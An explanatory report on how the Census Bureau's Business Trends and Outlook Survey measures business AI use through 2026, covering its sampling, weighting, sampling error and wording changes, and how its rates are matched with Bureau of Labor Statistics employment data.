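# The Census Bureau's survey of business AI use, and how it is read alongside Bureau of Labor Statistics data

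## How the Census Bureau measures business use of AI

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is a voluntary survey of American businesses with employees. The US Census Bureau runs it every two weeks and has included questions about artificial intelligence (AI) since September 2023. Researchers, investors and reporters read the results alongside data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to learn how fast AI is spreading and whether it is changing employment. The survey provides the share of businesses that use AI, and the BLS provides the number of jobs, the unemployment rate and measures of productivity.

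The main figure from BTOS is the AI use rate, the weighted share of businesses answering the question that say they used AI in the last two weeks. The expected AI use rate is the share that say they will be using it during the next six months. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Census Bureau economists, puts the use rate at 3.7 percent in September 2023. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table that the consultancy Kent Applied compiled from Census data, puts it at 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1, 2026. The Bureau changed the wording of the question twice between those dates, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing.

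BTOS grew out of a survey of small businesses during the pandemic. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) describes its purpose as providing timely information on economic conditions, and the Bureau did not build it to study technology. Most questions only require ticking a box, and respondents generally don't need to check company records. This makes the survey quick and easy to answer, but it also limits how much anyone can learn from the answers.

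### From the business register to an answer

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) defines the target population as nonfarm employer businesses with receipts of at least $1,000 in the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. The survey excludes agricultural production, railroads, the Postal Service, the central bank, investment funds and trusts, religious organizations, private households and government. It also excludes self-employed people with no employees. The survey did not include companies with more than one location until September 2023, although they account for most US employment, payroll and sales.

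Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses from its register. It sorts the register by industry sector and state and takes the same percentage of businesses from nearly every combination. Unlike many Census surveys, this one does not give large companies a higher chance of selection, as Bonney and colleagues point out. The sample therefore resembles the population of American firms, with many very small firms and few very large ones.

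The register is also out of date. For the sample used from July 2025 to July 2026, the Bureau took the 2023 register and removed businesses that had since closed, so a company founded in 2024 or 2025 presumably could not be selected. This probably lowers the measured AI use rate a little, because in the first months of the series the youngest firms had the highest rate (7.1 percent) and the oldest had the lowest (2.8 percent).

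The Bureau then splits the 1.2 million businesses into six panels of about 200,000, each with a similar mix of industries and places. The panels take turns receiving the questionnaire, one every two weeks. Each business therefore receives it every 12 weeks, four or five times in all, and then stays out of the sample for at least a year. Successive estimates come from entirely different businesses, while estimates 12 weeks apart come from the same panel.

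The Bureau sends a business its first invitation by email or letter and later ones only by email. Businesses answer online. Each collection closes at 11:59 p.m. on a Sunday. The Bureau drops late answers and does not edit the rest, so a careless or implausible reply goes into the estimate.

For most of 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" They could answer yes, no or do not know. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has used "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, a change the software developer Willison (2026) recorded in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The questionnaire, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), instructs companies to include all their domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions, so a company can answer yes if just one office uses a chatbot.

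The same survey can carry two dates, which makes it easy to copy the wrong figure. Businesses answer in the two weeks after the period they report on. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8 percent "as of May 3, 2026", the day the collection closed. The Kent Applied table lists that survey under April 19, the last day of the reporting period, and its entry for May 3 is the next survey, at 19.5 percent.

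### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

The Bureau calculates the unit response rate for each panel as

Unit response rate = 100 × R / (R + NR)

where R is the number of businesses that answered at least one question and NR the number that answered none. An invitation that never arrived counts as a nonresponse unless the Bureau has evidence that the business closed or falls outside the survey's scope.

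The survey's response rate averaged about 16 percent between September 2023 and February 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a research poster by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), reports that it had fallen to around 10 percent by the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses answered over a full rotation of six panels, or just under 20,000 per survey. That is still a very large sample, but the roughly 90 percent of businesses that did not answer may differ from those that did.

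The Bureau corrects for some of those differences by giving more weight to the kinds of businesses that respond less often. It does this in two steps, first within each combination of state and size class (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more), then within each combination of industry sector and size class. At each step, it calculates a group's adjustment factor by dividing the total weight of the businesses it sampled by the total weight of those that responded. If a group has fewer than ten respondents, the Bureau merges size classes.

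A made-up survey covers 800 businesses in one size class, with 200 from each of two sectors in each of two states, Ohio and Utah. Every business starts with a weight of 1.

| Group | Sampled | Answered | Weight after first factor | Final weight | Businesses represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, information | 200 | 32 | 10 | 6.25 | 200 |
| Ohio, construction | 200 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 200 |
| Utah, information | 200 | 16 | 20 | 12.5 | 200 |
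| Utah, construction | 200 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 200 |

In Ohio, 40 of 400 businesses answered, so the first factor is 10. In Utah, 20 of 400 answered, so it is 20. After this step, the information companies have a total weight of 640 and the construction companies have a total weight of 160, although the Bureau sampled 400 of each. The second factor is therefore 400/640 = 0.625 for information and 400/160 = 2.5 for construction.

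Suppose that half the responding information companies in each state use AI and no construction company does. The raw share of users is 24 out of 60, or 40 percent. The weighted share is 25 percent, because the weights restore construction to its actual share of companies. The correction is exact here because information companies are four times as likely to respond as construction companies in both states. Real response patterns are less regular, and the two factors do not correct for patterns specific to one sector in one state. They also do not distinguish a company of 25 people from one of 25,000, since both are in the top size class.

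A bigger problem arises if AI use itself affects whether a business answers. Suppose that, among information companies of the same size in the same state, AI users are twice as likely to answer as non-users. Then only a third of the sampled information companies use AI, and the true rate for all 800 businesses is about 17 percent, but the weighted estimate is still 25 percent. No adjustment by state, sector and size can detect this, because users and non-users are in the same cells and get the same weights.

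If AI users were one and a half times as likely to answer the survey as non-users, a published rate of 18 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 13 percent. If non-users were more likely to answer by the same margin, the true rate would be about 25 percent. Nobody has measured whether one group answers more often than the other, or which group it is. Because businesses answer online, the survey may well attract those that are more digital, and the questionnaire with extra AI questions used in the winter of 2025–26 had an opening page that told businesses the Bureau was interested in AI. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level, but the response rate has fallen from 16 to 10 percent, so it is hard to assume that the bias has stayed constant.

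### The percentage, and the people who do not know

With the weights settled, the published figure is a simple ratio:

AI use rate = 100 × (total weight of businesses answering yes) / (total weight of businesses answering the question)

The Census Bureau counts "do not know" as an answer, so businesses that choose it stay in the denominator. Bonney and colleagues show that the published AI use rate for February 2024 was 5.4 percent, but 6.0 percent without those businesses. The difference implies that about one in ten businesses, after weighting, was unsure. The effect on expected use was larger because nearly 23 percent of firms did not know whether they would be using AI six months later. Excluding them raised the expected rate from 6.6 to 8.6 percent.

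The stated reason for keeping businesses that answer "do not know" in the calculation is that uncertainty about AI is partly real. The person filling in the form may not know whether anyone has started on the company's plans for AI. When the Bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with the company's technical plans. Keeping these businesses in means that "do not know" has the same effect on the published rate as "no". Research using the 2018 and 2019 rounds of the older Annual Business Survey left such answers out, so its figure of 3.2 percent for 2016–18 is comparable with the BTOS rate that also excludes them, 6.0 percent, rather than the 5.4 percent that includes them.

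Some businesses are still unsure whether they use AI. In the survey for September 21 to October 4, 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses answered yes and 63.0 percent answered no, according to Kent Applied's count. The remaining 9.4 percent were unsure, and excluding them would raise the sector's rate to about 30.5 percent.

### Telling a change from noise

A different draw of businesses would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. To estimate it the Bureau uses a delete-a-group jackknife: it divides the sample into ten groups, leaves out one group at a time, and recalculates the rate from the other nine. If the ten results lie close together, the standard error is small. In the usual form of the method,

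Standard error = √[ (9/10) × sum of (rate without group g − full rate)² ]

With only ten groups the standard error is itself a rough estimate, uncertain by something like a quarter.

The Bureau's 90 percent interval runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. For a rate of 50 percent with a standard error of 0.5 points, that is 49.2 to 50.8 percent. Charts by the Bureau's researchers sometimes show the wider 95 percent interval instead, so the note under the chart is worth checking. The interval covers only sampling error, and bias from unequal response adds further error.

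The change in the use rate from one survey to the next was typically too small to distinguish from noise. For December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau pooled six panels and published a use rate of 5.0 percent with a standard error of 0.05 points. A single panel has a sixth of the respondents, so its standard error is √6 times as large, or about 0.12 points. The difference between two independent panels has a standard error √2 times as large as that, about 0.17 points, and multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. The use rate was then rising by about 0.15 points per survey, well within that margin, but the rise from 3.7 to 5.4 percent over the whole period far exceeded it.

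The margin of error has widened since, because fewer businesses answer and because a rate near 20 percent varies more from sample to sample than one near 5 percent. With about 19,500 respondents and a rate of 18 percent, the formula for a simple random sample gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points and a margin of about 0.65 points for the change between two surveys. The same formula comes close to the published figure for 2024. In the Kent Applied table, 14 of the 23 changes from one survey to the next between November 2025 and early October 2026 are smaller than the 0.65-point margin.

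Even a change that passes the test can mislead. The rate fell from 18.9 percent in the survey for January 25, 2026 to 17.5 percent in the next one, a drop of more than twice the margin, and two surveys later it was back at 18.9 percent. Panel rotation is a more likely explanation than one in fourteen AI-using businesses giving up the technology for a month, because the panel behind the low reading had also given a low one, 17.3 percent, 12 weeks before. The survey was also the first after the extra AI questions ended, which may have changed who answered. Comparing each panel with itself 12 weeks later avoids the problem of rotation, as does averaging six successive surveys so that every panel counts once.

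Estimates for single industries and size classes are noisier because each has fewer respondents. The U.S. Census Bureau found that AI use increased between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but it found no statistically significant change among smaller firms or in the information sector, where the rate was 39.7 percent. AI use may still have changed in those groups, but the survey could not distinguish a change from chance.

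### Counting firms and counting workers

The rates so far are firm-weighted. Apart from the corrections for nonresponse, each business counts once, whether it employs three people or 30,000. An employment-weighted rate counts each business in proportion to its number of workers. The two rates can differ widely. If nine firms have 5 workers each, a tenth has 255, and only the tenth uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 10 percent. The employment-weighted rate is 85 percent, because that firm employs 255 of the 300 workers.

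The real gap is smaller, because many small firms use AI and many large ones do not report using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the working paper behind the research poster, reports a firm-weighted rate of 18 percent and an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026. The firm-weighted rate suits questions about businesses, such as how many have taken up AI at all. The employment-weighted rate is a better starting point for questions about the labor market, but it means only that 32 percent of workers were at firms that used AI somewhere. Most of those workers may never have used it themselves.

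The employment-weighted rate is also less reliable than the firm-weighted rate. The sample has few very large companies, and each carries a lot of weight. Larger companies are also more likely to answer "do not know". In 2023–24, firms that gave this answer had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for AI users and 19 for non-users, according to Bonney and colleagues. Because these answers stay in the denominator, they lower the employment-weighted rate more than the firm-weighted one.

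Comparing a rate that counts every firm equally with one weighted by employment can make surveys seem to disagree more than they do. A Federal Reserve comparison (2026) lists 18 percent of firms using AI in BTOS in December 2025 and 78 percent, weighted by employment, in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty a month earlier. Weighting BTOS by employment raises its rate to about 32 percent, which narrows the gap from 60 points to about 46. The remaining gap must come from other differences between the surveys, such as their questions and respondents.

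Both kinds of weighting use the same answers, which are yes, no or "do not know". A shop whose owner drafted one advertisement with a chatbot counts as a user, and so does a bank that has rebuilt its fraud detection around machine learning. The core question has no follow-up on how often the business used AI, how many of its workers did, or how much it spent. The extra questions of 2025–26 help a little with how often businesses used AI, showing that 57 percent of users had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed.

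Firms can also wrongly answer no. Bonney and colleagues warn that firms may not report incidental use, or may not realize that a service they buy contains AI. Managers may also leave out AI that their staff use on their own. In the winter when 18 percent of firms reported using AI in a business function, 23 percent reported that their workers used it for work tasks.

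## Reading the trend when the question has changed twice

The Census figures on AI use form three separate series because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Every version begins "In the last two weeks, did this business use", but the rest of the question differs. Willison records all three wordings.

| First collected | What the question asks about | AI use rate, by period reported on |
|---|---|---|
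| September 2023 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023), 5.4% (February 2024), about 9.6% (September 2025) |
| November 17, 2025 | The same, but "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (to November 16, 2025), 19.8% (to April 19, 2026), 24.6% (to October 4, 2026) |
| October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", again in any business function | 24.2% (to October 18, 2026), 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) |

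*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve comparison of surveys, reports that the rate of business AI use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025. Those two numbers imply that the rate went from about 5.7 percent to about 9.6 percent.

### The break of November 2025

The Census Bureau deliberately kept the first question narrow. It wanted to count AI that went into what a business makes or sells, and to exclude AI used for what it calls "simple tasks like drafting emails". Once chatbots became ordinary office software, the question excluded much of the AI use in American businesses.

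In early 2025 the Bureau wanted to test a new set of extra AI questions, and it came across the problem in the process. Its plan, *Cognitive Interviewing for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, provided for up to 30 interviews in which staff would ask respondents how they understood the questionnaire as they worked through it. The core questions were included mainly for context. The interviews ended on June 20, 2025, according to a later Census Bureau notice.

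Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of what respondents said. Some thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI in hiring, accounting, project management or research, or in software they already had. Ramp sells expense software and publishes a competing measure of AI adoption, but the passages it quotes are the Bureau's own. They show how a business that uses AI could answer no, but not how often this happened, because the Bureau planned to interview only a few dozen businesses and to favor those that had already reported using AI.

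The rate went from about 9.6 percent in the last months of the old question to 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new one. Six weeks of growth at the usual pace would have added about half a point, so the new wording and anything else that changed with it account for roughly seven points. The extra AI questions started on the same day and may have led more AI users to respond. But those questions ended in February 2026, and the rate was back at its January level within a month, so the wording probably explains most of the jump.

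No single factor converts the old series into the new one. Allen finds that the reported rate rose by 47 percent at the break in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. A factory that used AI for accounting but not in production could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. For a consulting firm, the line between production and the rest of the business is much less clear, so the new wording made less difference.

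The Bureau therefore began a new series. According to Ramp, a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting over. Ramp supports the change but calls the older data essentially worthless. That goes too far, since growth between 2023 and 2025 can still be measured within the old series. Users did lose a link between the two series, because no period has a rate for both wordings.

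The government shutdown of October 1 to November 12, 2025 made the break in the series harder to interpret. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, dates the last observation under the old wording to October 5. The next covers the two weeks to November 16, so two surveys are missing just when an overlap between the wordings would have been most useful. (If October 5 is the day a collection closed, the gap is two weeks longer.) The Bureau announced the new wording on December 3, more than two weeks after it began using it. A chart that plots the whole period as one line shows AI use more than doubling between September 2025 and September 2026, but about half of that rise comes from the change of question.

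### How fast AI use has grown

Readers can still compare growth across the break if they measure each series separately, but the result depends on whether they use percentage points or percent growth. A rise from 2 to 4 percent and a rise from 48 to 50 percent are both two points, but the number of users doubles in the first case and grows by only about 4 percent in the second. Percent growth, however, has to slow as a technology spreads, since a rate of 60 percent cannot double.

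Log-odds are a compromise. The odds are the share of businesses that use AI divided by the share that do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)). New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. The pace between two dates is

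Pace = [ln(p₂/(1−p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1−p₁))] / years between them

Under the second wording, the rate rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent in 46 weeks. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.444, from −1.565 to −1.120, or 0.50 a year. The table below is this report's own calculation from the published rates, not a Census Bureau estimate.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 3.7% to 9.6% | 17.3% to 24.6% |
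| Length | 2 years | 46 weeks |
| Percentage points a year | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Percent growth a year | 61 | 49 |
| Change in log-odds a year | 0.51 | 0.50 |

AI use has risen almost three times as fast in percentage points under the second wording as under the first. Its percent growth has slowed, but its growth in log-odds is the same under both wordings, with the odds multiplying by about 1.65 a year. If the Bureau had kept asking the old question and the odds had kept growing at this pace, the rate would have been about 15 percent in October 2026.

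The close match is partly luck. Ending the first stretch at 9 or 10 percent instead of 9.6 gives 0.47 or 0.53. Starting it in February 2024, at 5.4 percent, gives only about 0.4, because the rate rose quickly in the first winter and then hardly moved until the autumn. Poleg fits two straight lines to the old series and finds that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls that date exploratory because the method selects the best-fitting break.

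The second stretch is uneven too. The pace was 0.39 a year from November 2025 to April 2026 and 0.61 from April to October. Averaging six surveys at each point gives nearly the same contrast, so noise in single surveys is unlikely to explain it. Changes in the survey could explain some of it. The extra AI questions may have raised the early readings, and the new sample due in July 2026 would have brought in younger firms, which tend to use AI more.

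Using log-odds also assumes that every business could eventually use AI. If only half ever will, the same data give a rise of 0.54 a year for the first stretch and 0.69 for the second, which would be a clear acceleration. The figures are therefore good evidence that the spread of AI has not slowed since 2025, but weaker evidence on whether it has sped up.

### Large firms and the summer of 2025

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. In Willison's version, the adoption rate for firms with at least 250 employees peaked at about 14 percent in July and fell to about 12 percent by August. The rate had also begun to dip for some groups of smaller firms. It looked as if large companies were starting to give up AI.

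The line was based on few businesses. By Allen's count, firms of this size made up 2.2 percent of BTOS responses in late 2025, or about 440 per survey. At a rate of 13 percent, the standard error for a single survey is about 1.6 points. The chart averages six surveys, and the margin of error on the change between two averages a month or two apart is a little over one point. The two-point fall is larger than that, but it was also the most striking movement among seven lines. The Bureau had also replaced its whole sample in July, so the later averages increasingly came from a different set of large firms.

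Willison updated the chart in November 2026. Under the second wording, the six-survey average for the largest firms rose from around 30 percent early in the year to 40.7 percent by October 4. That is growth of roughly 0.7 a year in log-odds, faster than the 0.48 for all businesses over the same period. Because the question had changed, this does not prove that the 2025 dip was an error. Allen also sees growth slowing around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the large industries examined, so there may have been a real pause, but large companies were not turning away from AI.

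The same update has the latest averages for every size of firm:

| Employees | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–19 | 20–49 | 50–99 | 100–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use rate, six surveys to October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 27.9% | 33.5% | 40.7% |

The rate is lowest at firms with five to nine employees, and the smallest firms use AI about as much as those with 20 to 49. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the national rate mostly follows theirs. It averaged 23.3 percent over the same six surveys. The gap between large and small firms was much narrower under the old wording, when the rates for all size classes were between about 7 and 13 percent. A large company has more departments where someone might use AI, and the new question covers all of them.

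Differences between sectors are at least as wide. In the two weeks to April 19, 2026, the rate was 39.7 percent in information, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The rate in professional services was about 33 percent at the end of 2025, and Allen's figures imply about 12 percent for manufacturing. In health care and social assistance, it was 25.3 percent in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. That sector has stayed above the national rate, but Kent Applied calculates that the gap shrank from 2.9 percentage points in the first 12 weeks of the second series to 1.8 in the last 12. Within the sector, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

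### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The second change of wording followed an executive order and had nothing to do with measurement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Bureau put the new term into the survey less than three weeks later.

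In the wordings Willison records, the examples in the question also changed, from techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition to uses such as data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. The two changes could push answers in opposite directions. Some respondents may take "Super Intelligence" to mean something far more advanced than the chatbot they use, while others may recognize their own use of AI in the new examples.

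The share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 10 to 11 percent in the last four surveys of 2025 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The article appeared on December 3, shortly before that day's Census release, so the 13.9 percent figure presumably comes from one of the first two surveys with the new term. In those two surveys, 24.2 and 25.0 percent of businesses answered yes, which leaves about 61 or 62 percent for no. In the last four surveys of 2025, about 17.5 percent answered yes and about 72 percent answered no.

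The share of "do not know" answers rose by about three points, several times what sampling error could produce. But the comparison spans almost a year, and the share may have drifted upward before October. There is a later figure for health care, 9.4 percent in the last survey that asked about AI, but that is one sector. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name. To establish one, the Bureau would have needed to give the old and new wordings to random halves of the same panel.

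The new wording seems to have had little effect on the AI use rate. The rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent when the question changed, a drop within the margin of error of about 0.7 points, and then rose to 25.0 percent. The 24.2 and 25.0 percent readings are 2.4 and 2.6 points higher than those from 12 weeks earlier, when the same panels answered the old question. In the four surveys before the change, the average rise over 12 weeks was 2.8 points. Businesses that do not know stay in the denominator, so additional uncertain answers lower the rate only if they come from businesses that would have answered yes to the old question. Most of these businesses would probably have answered no, although the new examples may be hiding a loss of some yes answers.

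Single sectors are easier to misread. The rate in health care fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent when the term changed, but the new wording may not be the cause. The sector's rate also fell three points between the surveys for January 25 and February 8, 2026, when the question stayed the same, and the rate in the panel behind the 24.6 percent figure had been 23.5 percent 12 weeks earlier. An average of all six panels under the new term won't be possible until the survey for the two weeks ending December 27. Until then, it is safer to end the second series at October 4 and show the later readings separately.

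### What businesses expected, and what happened

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper that the Bureau of Economic Analysis released in July 2026, Highfill and Samuels compare the AI use rate that businesses expected with the actual rate six months later. They find that AI first spread more slowly than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at about the expected rate. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. That error is modest now but would have been large in 2024, when only about one business in twenty used AI.

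Census figures confirm that businesses at first overestimated their future AI use. In February 2024, their answers implied that 6.6 percent would be using AI by early autumn, but the actual figure that September was about 5.7 percent. The evidence for autumn 2023 is less clear. The trade publication TechInformed, citing the study, reports that businesses then expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but that it grew by 14 percent. Bonney and colleagues show a rise from 3.7 to 5.4 percent over nearly the same months. That is growth of 46 percent, which would mean that businesses had underestimated the increase.

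By 2025 the forecasts were closer. At the start of the year, about 9 percent of businesses planned to use AI within six months, and Allen finds that the actual rate had reached that level by the end of June. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using it, and just over 21 percent were in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still expected less growth than they later reported.

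Since then businesses have again underestimated their use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the expected rate ranged from 20 to 23 percent. The actual rate had passed the top of that range by late August and reached 24.6 percent in early October. One likely reason is that some businesses that answered "do not know" about their future use started using AI.

Both changes of wording limit these comparisons. In the summer of 2025, businesses forecast their use of AI in producing goods or services, but by the date those forecasts covered, the Bureau was asking about AI use in every business function. Comparing the forecasts with the 17.3 percent figure for November 2025 would make businesses seem to have greatly underestimated their use of AI, even though most of the difference came from the new question.

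## Matching AI use to Bureau of Labor Statistics data

To find out whether employment changes where AI use is high, an analyst has to pair the AI use rate with BLS job data. The analyst could use any of five BLS sources, which count different things.

| BLS source | What it counts | How often | Most useful detail | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey | Jobs on employers' payrolls | Monthly | Industry | Are jobs growing more slowly in industries that use AI? |
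| Household survey | People, with or without work | Monthly | Age, education, occupation | Which workers are doing worse? |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) | Jobs covered by unemployment insurance | Quarterly, about half a year late | Narrow industries within counties | Do places or small industries with more AI differ? |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | Monthly | Broad industry | Are employers laying people off or hiring less? |
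| Labor productivity | Output per hour worked | Quarterly, and yearly for narrow industries | Industry | Do businesses produce more with the same work? |

The payroll survey is the usual choice for comparing industries. It draws on the records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for about 26 percent of nonfarm payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the jobs report for October. The survey counts a person with two jobs twice and excludes farm workers and most self-employed people.

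The household survey counts each person once and includes the self-employed. Its sample of about 60,000 households makes it much noisier than the payroll survey. Total employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month to be statistically significant, compared with 122,000 in the payroll survey. Analysts use the household survey anyway because it is the only one of the five sources with workers' ages and occupations. If AI mostly affected young programmers, analysts could easily miss the effect in industry payroll data.

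The QCEW counts nearly all jobs, using employers' unemployment insurance tax records, and the BLS uses those records to correct the payroll survey once a year. JOLTS is useful because it measures hires and departures separately, and a sector can shrink without any layoffs if employers stop replacing people who leave. Productivity is the hardest of the five to interpret because output per hour rises whenever hours fall faster than output, whatever the reason.

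### Choosing a measure of AI use

The AI use rate from BTOS is much lower than other measures. For late 2025, Allen compares it with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks executives. Ramp's index, which is based on payments, stood at 55.9 percent in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

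| Measure | Rate | Source of the data | What counts as use | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December 2025 | 18% | Whoever answers for the business | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% | Workers | Generative AI for their own job | Workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 78% | Senior executives | Any of seven kinds of AI technology | Firms, weighted by employment |
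| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Payment records | A payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's business customers |

Weighting by employment explains part of the gap between BTOS and the executive survey, since it raises the BTOS rate to 32 percent. The definition of AI also explains part of it. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, and a list can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. Allen reports that counting only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, lowers the executive survey's rate from 78 to 54 percent. That is still 22 points above the employment-weighted BTOS rate, even though BTOS counts every kind of AI.

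The remaining difference probably comes from who answers each survey. Executives know their companies' plans better than an accountant filling in a Census form, but they may feel pressure to report that they use AI. They can also count even light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

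Taken literally, the two surveys' results mean that more people used AI for work than worked at firms that used it. In the November 2025 survey of individuals, 35 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. BTOS implies that only 32 percent of workers were at firms that used any AI.

The two surveys cover slightly different groups of people, because BTOS leaves out government and the self-employed. Some businesses probably also answered no, or did not know, while their staff were using AI. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the gaps between surveys, because so many executives report that their firms use AI. Those reports show that executives know about the use, but the person who answers BTOS may not.

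Ramp's index is stricter than BTOS in one respect, since it counts a business only if it pays for AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, points out that the index misses free tools and AI features built into other software. Even so, Ramp's figure is more than twice the BTOS rate of 24.6 percent for early October. The index would count unused subscriptions and covers a month rather than two weeks, which could raise its figure, but the main reason for the gap is probably that companies that choose Ramp's software are more digital than the average business. The FRED Blog describes the figure as the share of "all businesses", but it covers only businesses that use Ramp. The index suits questions about paid demand for AI, such as when it took off or which AI company is gaining customers.

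For job counts, the employment-weighted BTOS rate is the best match, because the payroll survey counts jobs rather than firms. The regular BTOS tables give firm-weighted rates, but an analyst can approximate the other kind:

Employment-weighted rate ≈ sum over size classes of (share of workers in the class × AI use rate in the class)

In Allen's workforce figures, 26.6 percent of workers are at firms with fewer than 50 employees, 7.6 percent at firms with 50 to 99, 9.7 percent at firms with 100 to 249 and 56.2 percent at larger firms. Weighting the AI use rates for early October 2026 (about 23, 28, 34 and 41 percent) by those shares gives roughly 34 percent of workers at firms that use AI. This is probably too low. The Census Bureau's own calculation was already 32 percent the previous winter, when far fewer firms used AI. The top size class includes both firms of 250 people and firms of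 250,000, and AI use seems to keep rising with size within it.

The survey of individuals is a better match for the outcomes of individual workers, such as unemployment by age, because it records which workers use AI. The executive survey is more useful as an upper bound on how many workers could have access to AI through their employer.

The measures agree much better on the order of sectors than on levels. Allen has late-2025 rates for six sectors in both BTOS and the survey of individuals:

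| Sector | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance (and insurance) | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

The two measures rank sectors by AI use in the same order, except that finance and professional services change places. An analysis that uses only the ranking will therefore give similar results with either measure, but the choice may matter for one that depends on the size of the gaps between sectors. This is because wholesale trade is close to restaurants in one column and to real estate in the other.

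### Joining the two sources

The first mistakes in matching the data come from industry names, because the sectors in BTOS are narrower than the groups in the headlines of the jobs report. Professional services had 10.9 million jobs in October 2026, but the BLS group "professional and business services" had 22.6 million, because it also includes head offices, temporary staffing, security guards and cleaners. "Financial activities" adds real estate to finance and insurance. The BLS tables list the matching sectors further down.

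The industry codes also differ slightly because BTOS defines its coverage with the 2017 version of the industry classification, while the payroll survey uses the 2022 version. The revision mostly rearranged industries within sectors, so it matters more for narrow industries than for broad ones.

Most BTOS exclusions matter little when matching the survey to BLS data. The central bank, for example, has about 18,000 of the 6.6 million jobs in finance and insurance. The exclusion of religious organizations may matter more, because the code that the U.S. Census Bureau lists for them also covers civic, professional and grantmaking organizations. If the Census Bureau excludes everything under that code, nearly half the jobs in the BLS category "other services" are at organizations outside the survey.

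A bigger problem is that the Census Bureau counts businesses that operate in more than one sector only in its national rate, not in its sector rates. The payroll survey assigns each worksite to an industry by its main activity. A company with stores and a trucking division is therefore missing from the BTOS rates for both retail and transportation, while its workers are in the job counts for both.

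The sector rates reflect small firms even more than the national rate does. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but employ more than half of all workers. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The published rates for those sectors were 30 to 37 percent. The typical worker in these sectors was therefore more likely to be at a firm using AI than the sector rate suggests.

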